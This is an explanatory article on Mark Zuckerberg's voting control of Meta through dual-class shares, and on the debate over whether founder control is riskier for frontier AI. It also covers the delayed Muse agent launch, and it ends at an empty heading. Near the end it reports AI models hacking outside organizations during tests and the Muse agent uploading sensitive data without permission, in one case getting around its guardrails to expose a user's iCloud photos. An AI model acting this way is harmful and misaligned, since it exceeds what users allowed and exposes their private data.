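# Founder control at Meta and the checks on its AI decisions

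## How Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta

Meta Platforms is the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Mark Zuckerberg founded it as Facebook in 2004 and is now its chairman, chief executive and controlling shareholder. Meta earns its money mainly from advertising and had revenue of about $201 billion in 2025. It also develops frontier AI models, which are among the most capable, and builds the data centers that train and run them. Zuckerberg owns less than a seventh of Meta but casts about three fifths of the votes. Ordinary company law and the terms of Meta's charter, the founding document that a company files with the state, make this possible and determine what he can do with his control.

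### Shares, votes and directors

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It carries a claim on money, such as dividends or the proceeds of a sale, and usually a vote. Most companies give every share one vote, so a person with a tenth of the shares has a tenth of the votes. Shareholders elect a board of directors, which is legally responsible for managing the company, and the board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss him. Shareholders also vote on a few large decisions, such as mergers and charter amendments. They can put their own proposals on the annual ballot, but at Meta these proposals do not bind the board.

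Directors owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty. They must be loyal, putting the company's interest ahead of their own, and careful, informing themselves before they decide. A controlling shareholder also owes a fiduciary duty. A director's breach usually harms the company itself, but companies seldom sue the people who run them, so the law lets shareholders bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf. Any damages go to the company. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Notice of Pendency of the Action, Proposed Settlement of the Action* (2025) concerns a 2018 derivative suit at Meta that the parties have proposed to settle.

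That court has a say because Meta is incorporated in Delaware, although its headquarters are in California, and the law of the state of incorporation governs dealings between directors and shareholders. This could change if Meta reincorporates elsewhere. Reuters' *Meta in talks to reincorporate in Texas or another state, exit Delaware* (2025) reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that Meta was discussing a move with Texas officials. Meta had not moved by the spring of 2026. The agenda for that year's annual meeting did not include a move, and Husch Blackwell's *DEXIT*, a law firm's note on companies leaving Delaware, still describes Meta as only reportedly considering it.

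### One vote and ten votes

Meta has dual-class shares, meaning two kinds of stock with different voting power. Facebook's *Restated Certificate of Incorporation* (2012), the charter the company filed in the month it went public, gives each Class A share one vote and each Class B share ten. The public buys Class A shares. The company restated the charter when it changed its name to Meta in October 2021, and told investors that the name change did not affect shareholders' rights (Meta, 2021).

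The two classes of shares have equal financial rights. In February, Meta (2026) declared a dividend of $0.525 on every share of either class, or about $179 million on Zuckerberg's Class B holding. The charter protects outside shareholders by allowing the board to pay one class more than the other only if a majority of each class, voting separately, approves. This protection does not extend to voting power. In a merger, Class B holders may receive new shares with ten times the votes of those Class A holders get, without a separate Class A vote.

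The ownership figures come from Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document that a listed company sends to shareholders before its annual meeting. On April 1, 2026 there were 2,196,045,588 Class A shares and 342,377,716 Class B shares, or 2,538,423,304 in all. Counting one vote for each Class A share and ten for each Class B share gives 5,619,822,748 votes. Zuckerberg held 639,347 Class A shares and 341,823,978 Class B shares, 99.8% of the class. His position works out as follows:

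- Votes: 639,347 + (10 × 341,823,978) = 3,418,879,127, which is 60.8% of the total.
- Shares: 639,347 + 341,823,978 = 342,463,325, which is 13.5% of the total.

Zuckerberg has no financial interest in the Class A shares he votes, which belong to Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a research nonprofit. Excluding them doesn't change either rounded percentage. BlackRock, the largest outside holder that Meta lists, has nearly half as many shares as Zuckerberg but only 2.8% of the votes.

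### How far he could sell

Zuckerberg could sell a good deal of his stock and keep his majority. A Class B share that he sells on the market turns into a Class A share. Each sale therefore costs him ten votes and shrinks the total by nine, since the buyer still has one. If he sells *x* Class B shares, he reaches exactly half of the votes when

(3,418,879,127 − 10*x*) ÷ (5,619,822,748 − 9*x*) = ½

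which gives *x* ≈ 110.7 million. He could sell just under a third of his holding, worth about $83 billion at the price of $746.61 that Google Finance's *Meta Platforms Inc* showed on September 25, 2026, and still outvote everyone else together with 9.1% of the company. The figure has little to do with Meta's particular numbers. Wherever one person holds all of the ten-vote stock and everyone else has one vote a share, the majority lasts until that person's stake falls to one eleventh.

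Zuckerberg is just as unlikely to lose control through dilution, the other way founders usually lose it. Meta would have to issue about 1.2 billion new Class A shares, more than half the number that now exist, before he lost his voting majority.

Facebook's *Form 10-K* (2020), its annual report for 2019, lists 444.7 million Class B shares in January 2020. The class has shrunk by 23% in the six years since, but its portion of the votes has fallen only from 64.9% to 60.9%, partly because the number of Class A shares fell too.

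Until Class B stock falls below 35% of the votes, Meta cannot merge into another company or sell substantially all of its assets without the consent of a majority of Class B, voting as a separate class. The rule exempts mergers that leave Class B with most of the votes in the combined company. Zuckerberg effectively controls the Class B vote, so he could keep this veto even after losing his majority of the total vote.

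| Class B shares sold | Portion of company left | Portion of votes left | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 60.8% | Majority on every ordinary vote |
| 110.7 million | 9.1% | 50% | Majority ends; veto over a merger or sale remains |
| 212.7 million | 5.1% | 34.9% | Special veto over a merger or sale ends |

However few Class B shares remain, a majority of them, voting separately, must approve any change to the charter's provisions on the two share classes, including the ten votes each Class B share carries.

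### What the majority allows

Zuckerberg's first power is over the board. All of Meta's directors stand for election every year, and the two classes of shares vote together, so Zuckerberg, with 60.8% of the votes, decides any contest. He can also remove directors between annual meetings. Section 141(k) of Delaware's corporation statute lets the holders of a majority of the votes remove directors "with or without cause", as the law firm Morris James (2016) explains, unless the board has staggered terms or the company uses cumulative voting. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* cites a 2010 ruling, *Kurtz v. Holbrook*, for the rule that only shareholders can remove a director. Meta's board could therefore remove Zuckerberg as chief executive but not as a director.

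Zuckerberg can also use his votes without a shareholder meeting. Delaware allows shareholders to act by written consent, which means a resolution takes effect once holders with enough votes to pass it sign a document. Meta's charter permits this as long as Class B shares have a majority of the votes. *Klaassen v. Allegro* (Laster 2013), a Delaware opinion, describes a chief executive's attempt to use this power. In a dispute over whether he was still head of Allegro Development Corporation, Eldon Klaassen argued that as majority holder he had removed two directors by written consent and filled three seats. Similarly, if Meta's board dismissed Zuckerberg, he could replace the directors soon after, and the new board would be free to reappoint him.

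Zuckerberg's control of the board has limits. Only the board can set the number of directors, so he could replace directors but not add seats to outnumber them. Meta's settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection and competition agency, also sets conditions for membership of certain board committees. Meta warns investors, in text that appears in TipRanks' *Risk Factors*, that Zuckerberg can control the election of directors and "in some cases" their replacement.

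Zuckerberg's voting majority lets him rewrite the bylaws, the internal rules on matters such as meetings and nominations, on his own. He can also block any charter amendment or merger that goes to a shareholder vote. He cannot pass either alone, because Delaware law requires the board to approve it first, but he can replace the directors.

### Chairman, chief executive and controlled company

Besides holding majority control, Zuckerberg runs the company. According to Meta's *Leadership and Governance* page, he is responsible for overall direction and product strategy, and leads the development of core technology and infrastructure, which now includes AI. He is both chief executive and chairman of the board that supervises the chief executive. Either post entitles him to call a special meeting of shareholders, which outside shareholders cannot do, however many shares they own.

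Meta presents its lead independent director, Robert Kimmitt, as the check on Zuckerberg's power. The independent directors appoint him each year. He can call board meetings, add items to the agenda and lead sessions without management. He also gives Zuckerberg the directors' assessment of his performance as chief executive. These powers let him bring a matter before the board, but not veto a decision.

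Meta is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules because one person has more than half of the votes for directors. Nasdaq normally requires independent committees for pay and nominations and a majority of independent directors, meaning people with no relationship to the company that would interfere with their judgment. Controlled companies are exempt, but Meta has chosen not to use the exemption. Its *Corporate Governance Guidelines* (2025) commit it to a majority-independent board, and the board judged eleven of the twelve directors nominated in 2026 to be independent. Nasdaq doesn't require this commitment, and the board could drop it by amending the guidelines. The commitment also doesn't change who controls the vote, since independent directors need the majority holder's support just as other directors do.

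### If he sells down, leaves or dies

Meta's charter would slow the transfer of power to other shareholders if Class B lost its majority of the votes, which would happen after Zuckerberg sold about 111.6 million shares. The board would then become staggered (or classified), with directors divided into three groups serving three-year terms and only one group up for election each year. Shareholders could remove a director only for cause, such as serious misconduct, and only the board could fill a vacancy unless it chose to let shareholders do so. Shareholders could no longer act by written consent, and they would need two thirds of the votes to change the bylaws or the parts of the charter that contain these protections.

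The directors in office on that day, elected while he had the majority, would assign themselves to the three groups. An opposing investor would have to win two annual elections in a row to replace most of them. *Doubling Down on Plain Language* (2017), a law-review article on director removal, explains that staggered terms work so well against takeovers because few bidders will keep a hostile offer open through the thirteen months that can separate annual meetings. Zuckerberg would still have nearly half of the votes, so he would be better placed than anyone to win those elections.

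His votes do not depend on his job. Class B shares convert to Class A when their holder transfers them to someone outside a permitted circle, or when a majority of Class B chooses conversion for the whole class. No provision refers to his employment, his age or the passage of time. Meta thus has no sunset clause, the term that at some companies ends extra votes after a set period or event. If he resigned as chief executive tomorrow he would keep 60.8%. (The company once planned to issue non-voting Class C shares, with which he could have sold far more without losing control, but abandoned the idea.)

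Zuckerberg's shares could keep their ten votes each after he dies. The recipients who can keep the extra votes include a holder's spouse, parents, siblings, descendants, family trusts and estate representative. Meta's risk factors state that on Zuckerberg's death his shares will go to the people or entities he has designated. If those are relatives or qualifying trusts, the shares will keep their ten votes, and heirs who have never worked at Meta could control it. Shares that he gives directly to a charity can keep the extra votes during his lifetime but lose them when he dies. Fortune (2024) reported that Meta had warned investors about his combat sports, extreme sports and recreational flying, which carry a "risk of serious injury and death".

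Zuckerberg might lose votes against his will only through borrowing. He has pledged 12 million Class B shares as security for debt. He keeps the votes on pledged shares, but a lender who seized them and moved them outside the group of permitted holders would receive ordinary Class A stock. The pledged shares are about 3.5% of his holding, too few to threaten his voting majority.

### Outvoting him and constraining him

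On the figures above, no one can outvote Zuckerberg in an ordinary shareholder vote, and that will remain true unless he chooses to give up a large block of stock. The charter's only exception is that the board may issue up to 100 million preferred shares, with whatever voting power it decides, without shareholder approval. Directors could in theory use these shares to create a rival voting bloc, but they would have to act before he removed them and then defend themselves in court against claims that they had breached their duties.

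The first claim does not imply the other, that no one can constrain him. Under the charter, the board directs the company's business, and Zuckerberg has one of its twelve votes. Directors could lawfully refuse him something, though they would risk their seats. Replacing them would be public and would affect recruitment, the share price and perhaps litigation. Judges and regulators can also give Meta orders, and the FTC settlement already governs who may sit on some of its committees. Lenders can decline to lend, and investors who cannot outvote Zuckerberg can sell their shares.

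Each of these parties has some formal or practical means of resisting him. The share register does not show whether any of them can change Meta's decisions about what AI it builds, what it releases or how much it spends.

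## The case that one person's control of Meta is a danger in AI

Two groups of critics object to Zuckerberg's control of Meta. Investors and scholars of corporate law worry about what it costs the other shareholders. Commentators on AI worry about what it could cost everyone else. Together their objections form a single argument:

1. A controlling shareholder who owns a small part of a company bears only a small part of the losses he causes.
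2. Nobody can remove him, so his mistakes last until he corrects them.
3. Mistakes in frontier AI can harm people who own no shares, and some of those mistakes are permanent.
4. One person's unchecked judgment is therefore riskier in AI than it was in social media.

### A small part of the losses

Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard Law School and Kobi Kastiel of Tel Aviv University set out the economic reasoning in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2018). The paper starts from two pressures that normally keep a company's leaders working for its shareholders. Where ownership is widely spread, a manager who does badly can lose his job. A majority owner doesn't face that risk, but he bears most of any loss himself. Someone with most of the votes and little of the stock faces neither pressure. Bebchuk and Kastiel use the term "small-minority controller" for a person who holds a voting majority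 with less than 15% of the equity, which includes Zuckerberg, who holds 13.5%. *How to Control Controller Conflicts* (2025), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, names Meta and Google as prominent examples of the dual-class companies where such controllers are common.

Suppose that some action lowers the company's value by ∆V and gives the controller a private benefit, B, that he does not share with other shareholders. If he owns a fraction α of the company, his own stock loses α∆V. He gains overall whenever

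α∆V < B, or equivalently ∆V < B ÷ α.

For Zuckerberg, 1 ÷ α is about 7.4, so he gains overall from any decision that gives him a dollar of private benefit and costs Meta less than about $7.40.

Suppose a hypothetical project costs Meta $20 billion and brings in only $15 billion. Zuckerberg would bear $675 million of the $5 billion loss through his shares. If the project is worth $1 billion to him personally, he would still gain $325 million by approving it, while the other shareholders would lose $4.3 billion. An owner whose stake matched Zuckerberg's 60.8% of the votes would bear about $3 billion of the loss, more than the $1 billion personal benefit, and would reject the project.

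A controller's private benefits can be non-financial. Bebchuk and Kastiel's examples include acquisitions that raise his stature, staying on as chief executive when someone else would do the job better, and strategies that enhance his legacy or "move the world in a direction that he favors". The last example fits AI well, since a founder might accept a poor return to shape the technology.

The bias also grows faster as the stake gets smaller. Bebchuk and Kastiel calculate that, for a private benefit of $100 million, a fall in ownership from 30% to 25% raises the loss a controller would tolerate by about $67 million, while a fall from 10% to 5% raises it by $1 billion.

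Zuckerberg's economic stake in Meta is likely to shrink while his control stays intact. In October 2026 Meta revived the non-voting Class C shares it had once abandoned. According to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares* (2026), every holder will receive one Class C share for each existing share, and Meta expects to issue more over time to raise capital, pay employees and buy companies. Hoffman (2026), in *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*, points out that none of these uses would dilute Zuckerberg's control. He held 13.4% of the company on October 1. He may sell a fifth of his Class C shares at once, which dpa-AFX's *Meta Creates Nonvoting Stock To Help Zuckerberg Pay California Billionaire Tax* (2026) puts at a tenth of his economic stake.

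| Portion of the company owned | Loss to the company that a $1 billion private benefit would offset |
|---|---|
| 60.8%, if Zuckerberg's ownership matched his votes | $1.6 billion |
| 13.5%, his holding in April 2026 | $7.4 billion |
| 12.1%, after the permitted Class C sale | $8.3 billion |
| 11.0%, if Meta then also issued new Class C stock equal to a tenth of its shares | $9.1 billion |

A separate agreement restricts Zuckerberg's sales of the remaining Class C shares, so he cannot sell much of his stake without also giving up voting influence. The agreement does not cover new stock that Meta issues to other people, which will still reduce his ownership but leave his voting power almost unchanged.

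The formula gives the direction of a bias but cannot show that any particular project at Meta is wasteful. Bebchuk and Kastiel say that a smaller stake will not always lead a controller to put himself first. They also acknowledge that he may take more risks than a majority owner would, which could suit investors who spread their money over many companies. Zuckerberg's 13.5% stake in Meta also exposes him to large losses. A shareholder proposal for equal voting, reproduced in *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, an entry in the investor network PRI's database, blames "uncontrolled AI spending" for a fall in October 2025 that cut Meta's market value by $214 billion. Zuckerberg's share of that loss was about $29 billion. Prestige would have to matter a great deal to him to make up for losses on that scale, though someone with a fortune in the hundreds of billions may well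 value it that highly.

Bebchuk submitted an expert report in the litigation over Meta's earlier Class C plan, so he was not a detached observer of the company. But he and Kastiel cite studies that link a wide gap between votes and ownership to lower company value. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) have since argued in *Controllers Unbound* that the problem is getting worse, because Delaware's recent loosening of its rules will let controllers take larger private benefits, at an even larger cost to public investors.

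### Mistakes that only he can end

Because Zuckerberg can replace any directors who dismiss him, critics infer that a bad strategy at Meta lasts until he abandons it. In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Bebchuk and Kastiel argued that a founder's particular insight may justify extra votes when a company goes public, but that this advantage tends to fade as markets and technology change, while the founder still has an incentive to keep control. They recommended that the extra votes expire after a fixed period unless the other shareholders choose to extend them.

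Zuckerberg rejected a milder version of this in 2026. The special committee for the Class C plan proposed sunset clauses that would have turned his Class B shares into ordinary ones after events such as his death, disability, departure from the company or a large reduction in his holding. CNA reports that he indicated he would not support these clauses or any other step that would cost him voting control. Class A shareholders did not vote on the plan because his approval was enough, according to Geo News' *Mark Zuckerberg's California wealth tax deal, explained* (2026).

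Large investors have opposed dual-class shares for years. Bebchuk and Kastiel list Fidelity, Vanguard and the Californian pension funds CalPERS and CalSTRS among those whose guidelines reject them. They also quote the Council of Institutional Investors (CII), an association of more than 140 pension funds, calling the structure "fundamentally flawed as a long-term capital model". The equal-vote proposal at Meta cites CII's recommendation that companies phase out unequal votes over seven years, and calls for Meta's board to follow a similar timetable.

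Its filers also list what they regard as governance failures at Meta, including regulatory fines, a $190 million privacy settlement, and harm to users that human-rights groups have documented. They also cite the April 2025 criticism by Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, that the company changed its moderation policies "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". The list shows that Meta has made costly mistakes, but not that unequal voting rights caused them, since companies with equal voting rights also pay fines and misjudge investments.

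Zuckerberg's critics also complain that he changes his mind too easily, which is in tension with the claim that his mistakes last. In *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*, Yank-Jacobs (2026) recalls that Zuckerberg began 2018 by promising to do more against abuse and foreign political influence on Facebook, but by 2019 was warning that platforms took too much responsibility for what people could say. Roy Austin, Meta's vice president of civil rights until March 2025, describes a similar change in *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* (Austin, 2026). He writes that Zuckerberg once invested in teams for responsible technology. He suspects most of those teams are now gone, but doesn't give a count.

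If these accounts are right, Zuckerberg can correct a mistake quickly once he sees it as one, but he can also drop a sound policy, including a safety commitment, just as quickly, because no one else at Meta has the power to keep it in place.

### Harm to people who own no shares

Bebchuk and Kastiel's formula concerns only the company's value, so it includes harm to outsiders only if the company ends up paying for it through fines, lawsuits or lost customers. Frontier AI could do far more damage than any company could pay for. In *Superintelligence is a dragon*, an August 2026 column in Platformer, the technology journalist Casey Newton gives the examples of an engineered pandemic and a catastrophic cyberattack. Newton complains that Zuckerberg never explains how his approach would handle a harm "we can't iterate our way out of".

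Iteration here means releasing a product, watching what goes wrong and fixing it. Social media allows this to a degree, because Meta runs Facebook on its own servers and can change how it selects posts for every user at once, although it cannot undo harm already done. Open weights allow much less. Once Meta publishes a model's weights, people can keep copies on their own machines, alter them and pass them on, so Meta cannot withdraw that model even if it later releases a safer version.

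A second opinion is worth most before a decision that Zuckerberg cannot reverse. He might realize a week after a release that it was a mistake and be unable to do anything about it. When Meta can reverse a decision, his readiness to change course is a real defense of his control, and waiting for other people's consent may do more harm than good. The risk of irreversible mistakes is the best reason to think that a form of control that was tolerable in social media might not be in AI.

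How much weight this argument carries depends on what Meta releases. According to *Кожна людина повинна отримати свій персональний ШІ*, on the Ukrainian news site Головне в Україні, Zuckerberg accepted in a July 2026 op-ed that powerful AI carries serious risks and that not all models need to be fully open. At present, though, his view of which models are safe to publish prevails if he insists.

Yank-Jacobs adds a harm that does not depend on open weights, which is that Meta could press its rivals to put speed ahead of safety. Anthropic, a rival developer, hopes its competitors will have to match high safety standards. But if a major company gains ground by putting speed first, companies that hold back risk falling behind. Meta could not exert much pressure while its models lagged, but Yank-Jacobs notes that Meta's Muse Wonder, released in October 2026, ranks among the most capable models.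 The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI called in September for "pacing" AI development, and Zuckerberg did not join them. His preference for speed could therefore affect safety at companies where he has no votes.

The evidence that frontier models are hard to control comes largely from companies other than Meta. Platformer cites incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organizations during security tests. Neither company has a founder who holds a voting majority, as Zuckerberg does at Meta. The incidents support the claim that AI can harm outsiders, but not the claim that founder control makes such harm more likely. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which competes with Meta.

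### Would equal votes make Meta safer?

Harm to outsiders does not by itself show that the problem is Zuckerberg's votes. Giving every share an equal vote would transfer power from him to other shareholders, and people who own no shares would still have no say.

Suppose releasing a model would add $2 billion to Meta's value and cause $10 billion of harm to outsiders, none of which Meta would have to pay for. Shareholders who care only about returns would want the release. Zuckerberg's stock would gain $270 million. If avoiding the harm matters more to him than that, he can refuse, and no one can dismiss him for it. A chief executive who answered to ordinary shareholders might lose his job for the same decision. Because Zuckerberg's stake is small, he bears little of the financial loss when he forgoes profit for Meta, whether to indulge himself or to be cautious. His control makes the outcome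 depend heavily on what he wants, which could be better or worse for the public than what investors want.

If each share carried one vote, Zuckerberg would still be the largest shareholder Meta lists, with 13.5% of the votes, and BlackRock's share of the votes would rise to about 6%. Most of the rest would belong to funds and individuals who hold the stock for its returns. Activist investors could also become powerful. Aggarwal and Eldar (2026) argue in *Disproportionate Influence* that hedge funds with single-digit holdings now dominate some American companies much as founders do. Ending Zuckerberg's majority might therefore shift control to another investor with a small stake.

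It is unclear what such investors would ask of Meta. In October 2025 they objected to how much it was spending on AI, and the equal-vote proposal does not mention the safety of Meta's models. If they could have forced a cut, Meta might have developed AI more slowly, and the public might have been safer as a side effect. But investors who want a return on data centers Meta has already built could equally press it to release models sooner or spend less on testing them. While the concern at Meta is that shareholders have too little power, Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports on a Harvard Law paper that treats shareholder power as a threat to Anthropic's commitment to safety.

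Critics of Zuckerberg reply that his control does not free Meta from commercial pressure, because the company still has to earn money and raise capital. Platformer observes that the policies in his August essay, such as faster approval of data centers and fewer restrictions on training data, closely match Meta's business interests. If so, the public faces the same profit motive it would under ordinary shareholders, plus Zuckerberg's private aims. Investors with holdings across the economy also have some reason to fear a disaster that would damage their other companies, whereas Zuckerberg's wealth is mostly in Meta.

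A leader whom others can remove must also persuade them to support his decisions. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government for a framework to slow and oversee AI development. One of them was Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research. Even someone that senior cannot make Zuckerberg answer her, but a board that did not depend on his votes might at least ask him to.

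This reply supports an independent check on Zuckerberg but doesn't show that shareholders should provide it. Bebchuk and Kastiel propose limits on the gap between votes and ownership, closer control of decisions involving conflicts of interest, and more independent directors, all to protect public investors. Austin instead wants elected leaders to set reasonable rules for AI. He accepts Zuckerberg's warning in *The Future is for Everyone* that absolute power has a poor historical record, and asks how that is consistent with the tens of millions of dollars Meta is spending against candidates who favor regulation. *Asshole shrugged*, a July 2026 commentary in Gazetteer SF, calls Zuckerberg himself the "extreme concentration of power" he warns about. Meta's political spending gives Zuckerberg some influence over whether a public regulator exists to restrain him.

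Any check also has to work before the harm occurs. Shareholders vote only once a year, and courts usually award damages afterward. If Zuckerberg missed a mistake in an open-weights release, it could be prevented only by someone with the power to delay publication, whether a director, a regulator or an outside evaluator.

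## The case for founder control

Defenders of founder control argue that founders want the votes because they expect a plan to pay off for everyone and fear that investors will stop it too early. Critics, by contrast, think founders are seeking benefits that other shareholders do not share.

### A plan that investors cannot yet value

*Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), by the law professors Goshen and Hamdani, develops the case for founder control at length. It uses "idiosyncratic vision" to mean a founder's sincere belief that a strategy will earn more than the market return. He may believe in the idea or in his own ability to carry it out, and he often cannot prove either, because sharing the details could help competitors and part of his case may rest on experience or intuition. Investors cannot tell whether a missed deadline comes from bad luck or bad management, so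 they want the power to dismiss the founder or close the business. The founder wants control so that they cannot do either while the strategy is still under way.

This can happen even if neither side is selfish. Suppose a project costs $10 billion and will bring in $40 billion if it works and nothing if it fails. It is worth doing if the chance of success is above 25%. A founder who puts the chance at 40% expects a profit of $6 billion, while investors who put it at 20% expect a loss of $2 billion. The investors would cancel the project if they had control, but a founder with control would go ahead. If he owned 13.5% of the company, the other shareholders would receive 86.5% of any profit. Bebchuk and Kastiel's formula does not settle this case, because the founder gets no private benefit and the two sides disagree about whether the project loses money.

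Goshen and Hamdani's main example is Henry Ford. The investors who controlled his first company wanted to sell cars at once, while Ford wanted to perfect the design, and the investors shut the company down. At his second company he again resisted moving straight into production, and the investors replaced him. He insisted on control of his third, the Ford Motor Company. Steve Jobs did not have that control at Apple in 1985, when the board sided with the chief executive against Jobs's sales strategy and Jobs had to leave.

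Goshen and Hamdani acknowledge that the investors who replaced Ford renamed his second company Cadillac and successfully produced the car he had designed. The example shows why founders value control, but not that they are usually right. In the $40 billion project, control helps shareholders only if the founder's estimate of 40% is closer to the truth than the investors' 20%. Zuckerberg has misjudged at least one large bet of this kind. He told the journalist Joanna Stern that he had expected the metaverse, the immersive virtual world he renamed the company after, to arrive before very advanced AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg Admits AI Moved Faster Than Metaverse Vision*.

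Meta's board has used a shorter version of the argument against past equal-vote proposals, saying that the share structure protects directors and managers from short-term pressure. It does protect them, whether their long-term plans are good or bad. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) warns that a founder may pursue a "costly, fanciful vision" that increases his personal impact and exposes the company to excessive risk. Outsiders can find it hard to tell such a plan from a sound one that needs more time.

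Goshen and Hamdani prefer a founder who holds a majority of the shares as well as the votes. They rate dual-class companies high on the freedom to pursue a vision, but also high on the risk that the controller will manage badly or take value from other investors. A founder with a majority of the shares has the same freedom, but they rate those risks as low to medium. They want the law to preserve the link between a controller's freedom and a large investment of his own. Zuckerberg's shares were worth about $255 billion in late September 2026, a large investment but far from a majority of the stock.

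Defenders of founder control can reply that shareholders agreed to it. As Goshen and Hamdani point out, investors who believe in a founder's abilities may accept dual-class shares despite the risks, and Facebook had them when it went public. That is a fair answer to a shareholder who complains about returns, but it doesn't apply to people who never bought the stock and could be harmed by Meta's AI.

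### What happens as the company ages

If founders' plans are worth more than investors can see, dual-class companies should do well, at least while the founder's insight is fresh. *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2024) tested this by comparing the market valuations of dual-class and single-class American companies from 1980 to 2019 and tracking the difference as the companies aged.

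Dual-class companies start out with higher valuations than similar single-class companies. In an earlier round of their research, Cremers and his co-authors matched dual-class companies that went public between 1980 and 2015 with similar single-class ones. The dual-class companies were valued 11% higher on average at the end of the year in which they listed (*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firms*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018). The premium tends to disappear about six years after a company goes public, according to Mendoza College of Business, where Cremers teaches. Meta passed the six-year mark in 2018.

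In the 2024 paper, Cremers and colleagues suggest that the early premium may come from founders' unique vision and leadership skills. They suggest that its decline may come from growing conflicts with other shareholders as the wedge, the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the company, tends to widen over time.

Zuckerberg's wedge, the gap between his share of Meta's votes and his share of its equity, was 47.3 percentage points in April 2026. It would grow to nearly 50 points if he sold the Class C shares he can sell immediately and Meta then issued new Class C stock equal to a tenth of its shares.

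Other research links the wedge to lower value. Claessens and colleagues (2002), whom Goshen and Hamdani cite, found that controlled companies were worth more relative to their book value when the controller owned more of the company, and less when the wedge was wider. Meta's wedge is unusually wide even for a dual-class company. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick's 2010 study *Extreme Governance* found that insiders at American dual-class companies owned 40% of the equity on average, about three times Zuckerberg's stake.

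Research on founders offers more support to defenders of founder control. Goshen and Hamdani also cite Villalonga and Amit (2006), who found that family ownership creates value for all shareholders only when the founder is still chief executive, or is chairman with a hired chief executive. Zuckerberg meets that condition, but a founder can fill either role without having extra votes.

None of these comparisons shows that a company would gain or lose value by changing its voting rules. A founder with an excellent record can persuade investors to accept ten-vote shares when a weaker founder cannot, so the early premium may reflect the founder's ability more than the extra votes. The average premium later shrinks until it is statistically insignificant, which is evidence that the advantage ends but not that old dual-class companies do worse than their peers. All of the studies measure value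 to shareholders, so they cannot show whether founder control makes a company's products safer for anyone else.

### Why some people want extra votes to expire

The fading premium is the main empirical argument for a sunset clause, such as Bebchuk and Kastiel's proposal that extra votes expire unless the other shareholders renew them.

The design of the clause matters, because each kind responds to a different worry:

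| What ends the extra votes | The worry behind it | What it would mean at Meta |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed period, such as seven years after listing | The founder's insight goes out of date | The extra votes would have ended in 2019 |
| The founder's death, disability or departure | Heirs may have the votes without the vision | Zuckerberg would keep control while he runs the company |
| A fall in the founder's stake below a set level, such as 10% | He bears too little of the losses he causes | No effect yet at 13.5%, but a limit on future sales and dilution |

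The founder-vision argument gives little reason to oppose the second kind, because it rests on one person's knowledge and conviction, which he cannot leave to his children along with the shares. Goshen and Hamdani insist on a large personal investment, which similarly fits the third kind. Zuckerberg rejected both kinds in 2026, in the form the special committee for the Class C plan had proposed, and so kept more power than the argument in his favor supports.

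The case for a fixed period is less clear. A clause that expired in 2019 would have ended Zuckerberg's majority before Meta's present spending on AI began, and people could disagree about whether that would have been a serious harm or a benefit. Founders can also have good ideas late. The average company in the Cremers study loses its premium after about six years, but shareholders cannot use that average to judge whether a particular founder has become less effective. A renewal vote would at least let shareholders, whose money is at stake, decide for themselves.

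### The delay of Muse

Defenders of founder control can also argue that a chief executive who cannot be fired is freer to be careful with AI, because he won't lose his job if a delay drives customers away. Ford's first quarrel with his investors was over such a delay.

The heads of three rival companies had just called for pacing, as The Straits Times' *Meta’s Zuckerberg favours evaluators over slowdown for AI* recounts, when Zuckerberg replied on X on September 15, 2026. In the post, which ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that each lab can take precautions on its own. As an example, he said Meta had "delayed shipping Muse for several months to focus on safety and security".

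Muse is a personal agent, a program that can send emails, book travel and make payments for its user. Meta developed it under the name Hatch and released it in the United States on September 8. Muse runs on a family of AI models called Muse Spark. Asianet Newsable's *Meta Reportedly Set To Roll Out ‘Hatch’ AI Agent Platform* lists releases of Muse Spark models in April, July and August. Meta therefore held back Muse, a consumer product, while it kept releasing more capable models.

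Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, said the company put off an April release to make the agent more secure, according to *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Outside reporting supports part of Meta's explanation. The Information's *Inside Meta’s Efforts to Ensure Its Upcoming ‘Hatch’ AI Agent Won’t Go* describes an extensive effort to make the agent safe before its release. In June, The Decoder's *Meta's Hatch AI agent could cost up to $200 a month* reported a plan for a broad launch in July, so the agent did come out later than Meta had intended.

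An earlier report fits less well with Meta's claim that safety, and not ordinary unfinished work, held Muse back from April. In May, Engadget's *Meta's AI agent plans reportedly include an OpenClaw competitor* relayed a report that Meta was still testing the agent with Anthropic's models and hoped to launch it near the end of the year. Meta may have had a working version in April and changed its plans several times, but the only evidence that safety caused the delay is the company's word.

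It is also unclear whether the delay required founder control. Meta's shares were down 15% for the year in August, so a chief executive with a less secure job might have felt pressure to launch sooner. But an agent that leaks its users' data is bad for business, and Zuckerberg told Stern that waiting was "the right thing for Meta". A chief executive who answered to shareholders could have given them the same reason, and rivals without a controlling founder paused work of their own in 2026. A delay that Zuckerberg imposed despite investors' opposition would be better evidence for defenders of founder control.

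The Straits Times reports that in the week of the launch, employees testing Muse said it had uploaded sensitive information without permission. In one case, an agent got around its guardrails and exposed a user's personal iCloud photos. Shah said Muse had met Meta's minimum requirements for safety and security. Zuckerberg's votes protected him when Meta went ahead with the launch, just as they would have if he had waited for fixes.

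### Liability and trust

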